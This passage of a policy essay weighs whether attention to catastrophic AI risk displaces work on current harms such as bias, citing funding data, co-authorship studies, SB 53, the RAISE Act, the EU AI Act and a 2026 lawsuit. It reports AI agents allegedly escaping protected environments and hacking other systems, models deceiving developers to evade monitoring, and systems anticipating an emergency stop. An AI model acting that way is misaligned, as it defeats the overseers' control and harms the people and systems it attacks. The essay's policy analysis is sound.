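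In 2023 Erich Grunewald made the main attempt to check this, comparing several indicators from before and after that spring's open letters. According to Häggström's summary, AI ethics seemed to gain substantial attention and resources over the rest of the year. Online searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose, and prominent critics of the focus on extinction gained followers on X faster than before. In a statistical model of the search data, interest in existential risk had little clear effect on searches for most other topics. Copyright was an exception, with slightly fewer searches than the model would otherwise predict.

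Grants also grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to campaign against biased AI. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

These figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding. But everything to do with AI was growing after the release of ChatGPT, and AI ethics might have grown faster without the warnings. Foundations can also take months to decide on a grant, so some of the August grants may have been decided before the letters. Grunewald, who works on AI governance, places himself closer to the safety side.

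Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers by keyword and found 2,874 on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. They also mapped who had written papers together, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

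The near-equal totals depend on the choice of conferences, so they are limited evidence that safety hasn't crowded out ethics. Two of the 12 conferences are devoted to ethics and society and published about 1,470 papers of all kinds in the period, while the one devoted to secure and trustworthy systems published 130. The count also leaves out work that appeared only as preprints or company reports.

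Roytburg and Miller's picture of two separate camps also needs some qualification, since 51% of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller emphasize that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the two communities. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is not due to the split. More convincing evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

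The separation between safety and ethics researchers could make distraction more or less likely. If few people can do both kinds of work, a new safety grant will draw few researchers away from ethics. But two communities that rarely work together may compete harder for the same funders and students. A map of co-authors can't show which is happening. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual careers and check whether people who moved into safety had been working on current harms, and whether anyone replaced them.

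### Legislators' time

Britain's two-day AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is probably the critics' best example. Its organisers devoted most of the discussion of risks to catastrophic ones. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it with climate summits, where governments focus on global warming rather than local air pollution because warming needs an international response. That is a reason for the choice, but current harms still got less time. However, interest in the summit gave Kamala Harris a larger audience for her London speech about current harms.

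*Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports on AI by American state legislative committees with research papers from a catalogue of AI risks, mostly in human-computer interaction. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the papers but in none of the reports.

Fear of an AI takeover did not occupy these committees. Counting topics is a rough measure, as the study acknowledges, because a report can mention misinformation in one sentence or devote a chapter to it. The count also covers only what committees wrote, and many decisions about an agenda leave no public record. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The state reports are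 evidence against this for one group of legislators, but they don't cover international bodies or national governments.

### Do current harms crowd out catastrophe?

Few people make the opposite claim, that current harms take attention away from catastrophic risk, though the same figures might support it. Even Hinton, who considers the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias, added that bias needs to be "confronted urgently" (quoted in Häggström).

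State committees might never mention an AI takeover because deepfakes and biased software take up their time, because legislators think a takeover is unlikely, or because they think only the federal government could do anything about it. The last reason resembles the defence of the British summit, with the two risks reversed. To show that current harms crowd out catastrophic risk, someone would have to find committees that dropped catastrophic risk from their agenda when a current harm came up.

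Hoes and Gilardi's article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines. They also had a group that read only about immediate harms, and could compare its fear of existential risk with the control group's. Stories about bias might change concern about extinction even if warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about bias.

The response to Adam Raine's death suggests that attention to current harms could either help or hinder efforts to reduce catastrophic risk. Searches for AI regulation rose after news of chatbots and suicide, and Trippenbach and colleagues hope to turn that interest into rules for the most powerful systems. But a legislator who has passed a law to protect teenagers from chatbots might feel they have dealt with AI and move on.

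## Do policies against one kind of harm come at the expense of the other?

A legislature can address both kinds of harm, as California's did in 2025. On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. On 13 October he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. Neither law weakened the other. Some measures could reduce both kinds of harm and many reduce mainly one, but a few force legislators to choose between the two.

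### Incident reports, audits and liability

Incident reporting could serve both aims, because regulators need to know what went wrong whether a chatbot harmed a teenager or a model escaped its developer's control. Whether it does depends on how a law defines an incident. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". This includes loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if either leads to injury or death. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

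SB 53 counts events much smaller than a pandemic or a major war as catastrophes. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. If a chatbot contributed to a thousand suicides in separate conversations, its maker would probably not have to report them.

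The definition may also miss events that alarm safety researchers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. An escape that physically hurts nobody seems to count under SB 53 only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

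The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident more broadly, including one death, serious harm to one person's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reporting duties apply both to the most capable general-purpose models and to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring. European regulators could therefore learn about suicides and cyberattacks through the same kind of report.

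An outside audit may cover only one kind of harm. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the third state law on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Auditors will check compliance with the Illinois law, which concerns catastrophic risk, so they have no duty to check whether a developer's model discriminates.

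New York City has required a different kind of audit since 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor compare how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the employer has to publish a ratio of 0.6. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found only 18 published audits, partly because employers can decide whether the law applies to their software. People designing audits for catastrophic risk could learn from this failure, even though their auditors would be testing for something else.

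Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent any harm it might have to pay for, whether to one family or to a whole city. The incentive weakens as the damage grows, because a company worth $1 trillion loses no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. The same complaint cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

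The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That could help a library whose computers an AI agent attacked, but it might do nothing for the family of someone like Adam Raine, who was using the product himself. His parents are relying on older product liability law.

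### Laws that serve mainly one aim

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines catastrophic risk almost exactly as California does. As amended, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue under the act.

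Like California's law, it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed this threshold, with about 30 projected for 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A landlord's screening program, a police department's facial-recognition software and an insurer's tool for predicting recovery times almost certainly fall below the threshold.

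These laws therefore do not regulate most current uses of AI, but that harms victims of those uses only if the laws also displace measures that would have protected them. New York's act contains a provision that it does not limit rights or remedies under other laws. ZwillGen (2025) reported that some states were considering bills on frontier models while others worked on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

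Illinois may be an exception. SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws but also prevents local governments from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If the ban is as broad as that summary suggests, Chicago could not require audits of hiring software as New York City does. Job applicants in Illinois would still have some protection, because the state has a law against discriminatory use of AI in employment.

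Rules on current harms have gaps on catastrophic risk. California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots regardless of the developer's size, and it lets an injured user sue. But it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the underlying model could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

The EU combined both aims in one law. It bans some practices, including social scoring and building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting people's pictures from the internet. It also sets rules for AI in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to fall into this category.

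Combining the two aims did not make them advance at the same pace. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on hiring and other high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models was still due to begin in August 2026. The Commission's main explanation was that technical standards for the high-risk rules were not ready, so the delay is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe displaced those rules.

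| Law or proposal | Current harms covered | Catastrophic risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Almost none directly | Single incidents with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost none directly | The same as in California, with faster reporting |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Almost none directly | Nearly the same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
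| EU AI Act, in stages since 2025 | Discrimination, surveillance, and unsafe systems in hiring, credit, benefits and policing | Large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models |
| FRONTIER Act, revised bill | Little, unless the government blocks a model over them | Dangerous advanced models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Little, unless the government refuses to approve a model over them | Dangerous advanced models, which would need approval before release |
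| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Some harm that models unintentionally do to third parties | Dangerous models, automated AI research and very rapid growth in capabilities |

### Trading state laws for a federal one

According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three federal proposals in the table would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

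Six months earlier, Congress was considering such an exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the override. In remarks carried by ArcaMax, he said states had already done far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

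Lawyers disagreed about what protections people would have lost. DLA Piper's *US Federal* concluded that state rules on companion chatbots would survive, because the override did not apply to AI after its release or to laws of general applicability. The laws most at risk were the rules for frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois. On that reading, Congress would mostly have replaced state protections against catastrophe with federal ones, and children using chatbots would have lost less protection than Steinhauser feared.

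In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the override. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version overrode new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's later revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The conflict was therefore over what legislators would trade for votes, since protecting people from a pathogen doesn't require leaving them exposed to a harmful chatbot.

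### What a pause would delay

A pause can create a more direct conflict because it could delay the medical advances that Andreessen and Bostrom hope for. The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities, but it would not impose a pause.

The benefits lost to a pause depend on which systems it stops. A freeze on new frontier models would delay discoveries that need a more capable general model than anyone has now, but it would not stop specialised systems such as a hospital's sepsis alerts or the software in a driverless car.

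A law that blocked new AI models could also prolong current harms. If a court counted an update like OpenAI's 2025 change to ChatGPT's replies about self-harm as a new model, users would have to keep talking to the older, less safe version. The law could make an exception for safety fixes, but developers would then have a reason to describe a more powerful model as a fix. Regulators would need to test whether an update had made the model more capable, and outside evaluators could help with this too.

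### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

Official agendas have shifted several times between the two concerns. At Britain's 2023 Bletchley Park summit, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration warning of potentially catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The declaration also mentioned bias and privacy, but many groups working on these issues were not represented at the summit.

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and individuals sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and objected that it gave too much attention to remote existential risks and left out workers and communities already affected by AI. Their examples included people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled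 by one when they applied for a loan.

Their complaint was partly about who had been invited. A government could have addressed it without dropping catastrophic risk, by giving some of the seats to unions or adding a day. An agenda is easier to enlarge than a treaty because participants can discuss an item without first agreeing on it.

The British government used the summit to launch an AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed this body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would study the most serious risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The government also gave the institute a team on criminal misuse, whose subjects include fraud and images of child sexual abuse, and criminals already use AI for both. The change therefore separated crime and national security from discrimination, rather than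 present harms from future ones.

International meetings on AI moved away from both current harms and catastrophic risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a shift from safety and governance towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as new capabilities renewed attention to the risks. Campaigners against biased software who lost influence after 2023 may therefore have lost it to ministers who wanted data centres, rather than to campaigners worried about extinction, who lost influence at the same meetings.

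### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). One plaintiff, Public Citizen, is an old consumer-advocacy group that also campaigns about AI's environmental damage. Another, Heat Initiative, works on children's safety online. The other two are the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI.

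The plaintiffs first allege that AI agents have already tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gotten into an Australian government health database, and sent Philadelphia police a false report. They then cite the companies' own warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster, and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to order a company to stop an unlawful business practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No court had ruled by the day after the filing. Their case is difficult to argue because no statute expressly forbids building superintelligence. Swenson reports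 that they claim the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of property, such as computer systems.

The plaintiffs also say that the threat from advanced models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They had a legal reason to say this. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by showing that it spent staff time fighting the practice it is suing over. The claim may well be true, and if so it would suggest that catastrophic risk can crowd out other causes. But a researcher would want to see the groups' budgets before using it as evidence.

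Groups with different priorities had worked together before. SB 53's supporters included the Service Employees International Union and organisations worried about AI going rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The Florida Attorney General had also blamed suicides and shootings linked to ChatGPT on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", a cause that safety campaigners would also cite.

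The November alliance is narrower than it first appears. The incidents at the start of the complaint all involve agents that acted without human control, and none resembles a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring decision. The plaintiffs also treat the executives' warnings as largely accurate, whereas Timnit Gebru considers such warnings a form of marketing. If the plaintiffs won, the chatbots that families are suing over could remain on sale, because the requested order concerns new models. The lawsuit shows that consumer and child-safety groups can work with people who fear extinction, but it offers little to someone whose main concern is discrimination.

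### A catastrophe made of smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a reason to work on both kinds of harm together. Most discussion concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. She adds accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

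In her main scenario, manipulation, insecure systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations make one another worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to warn, and a government that has lost its citizens' trust will find it harder to organise a response. A large cyberattack can then set off failures that spread from one part of society to another.

Some invented numbers show how this could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that shuts down power across several countries. If a healthy society has one chance in 1,000 of never recovering, the yearly risk of permanent collapse is

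0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005.

If years of smaller harms raise the chance of never recovering to one in 50, the risk becomes

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

The risk has grown twentyfold, although the attack is no more likely. A rule against AI-made propaganda could therefore reduce existential risk even if it prevented no attacks.

Müller and Spielkamp propose a similar causal chain in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decisions. They argue that human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and governments that can't coordinate fail to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but accept that researchers would have to test whether this bias exists.

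American frontier AI laws largely exclude accumulative risk. The laws in California, New York and Illinois use definitions based on a single incident, so developers do not have to consider how many small harms could together weaken a society. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harmful effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so it can more easily cover the accumulative risk that concerns Kasirzadeh.

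Her theory is hard to test. Societies have survived wars, depressions and long periods of censorship, and people who notice a gradual decline can act to reverse it. Damage would have to be permanent to count as existential, and showing that surveillance does harm is much easier than showing that its effects can never be undone. Each link in Müller and Spielkamp's chain also needs its own evidence, just as each step in an argument for an AI takeover does.

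Defending present victims this way is also risky. Someone who opposes wrongful arrests because they may contribute to the collapse of civilisation has less reason to object to a wrongful arrest that would not contribute to it. Kasirzadeh's account works better as an additional reason to reduce current harms than as the main one.

### Dangers that nobody can practise on

In 2019, well before the public dispute, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the division into two camps was a mistake and called for joint work. Research that makes systems more reliable and easier to understand can help with both sets of problems, and the rules and institutions governments create for present systems will shape what they can do about later ones. For example, an agency that has spent years inspecting hiring software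 will have trained staff, legal powers and some experience with companies that withhold information.

Müller and Spielkamp doubt that this cooperation can last while longtermists treat existential risk as categorically more important than present harm. Their objection is weaker against those who fear extinction because it would kill people alive today, since such people can support a law on chatbots without giving up any part of their view.

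Some catastrophic risks have no small-scale version, which is a harder problem for Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. Regulators can learn from past biased hiring decisions because future ones will resemble them. But a system able to outplan all of humanity may have little in common with weaker systems, which might behave well only because they would fail if they tried anything else. In that case, good results on today's models would give false confidence about later ones.

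Researchers can still practice on parts of the problem. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In one method, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against another system, often a copy of itself, and a person who could not have judged the answer alone decides which side won. Researchers can test debate now on questions that are too hard for the person but have known answers. They cannot test it this way on questions whose answers no human can check.

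The agents that escaped in 2026 also gave companies practice at detecting a breakout and shutting systems down. A company that rehearses an emergency stop learns whether its staff respond in time and whether the switch works, but not what happens when the system has anticipated the stop and prepared for it.
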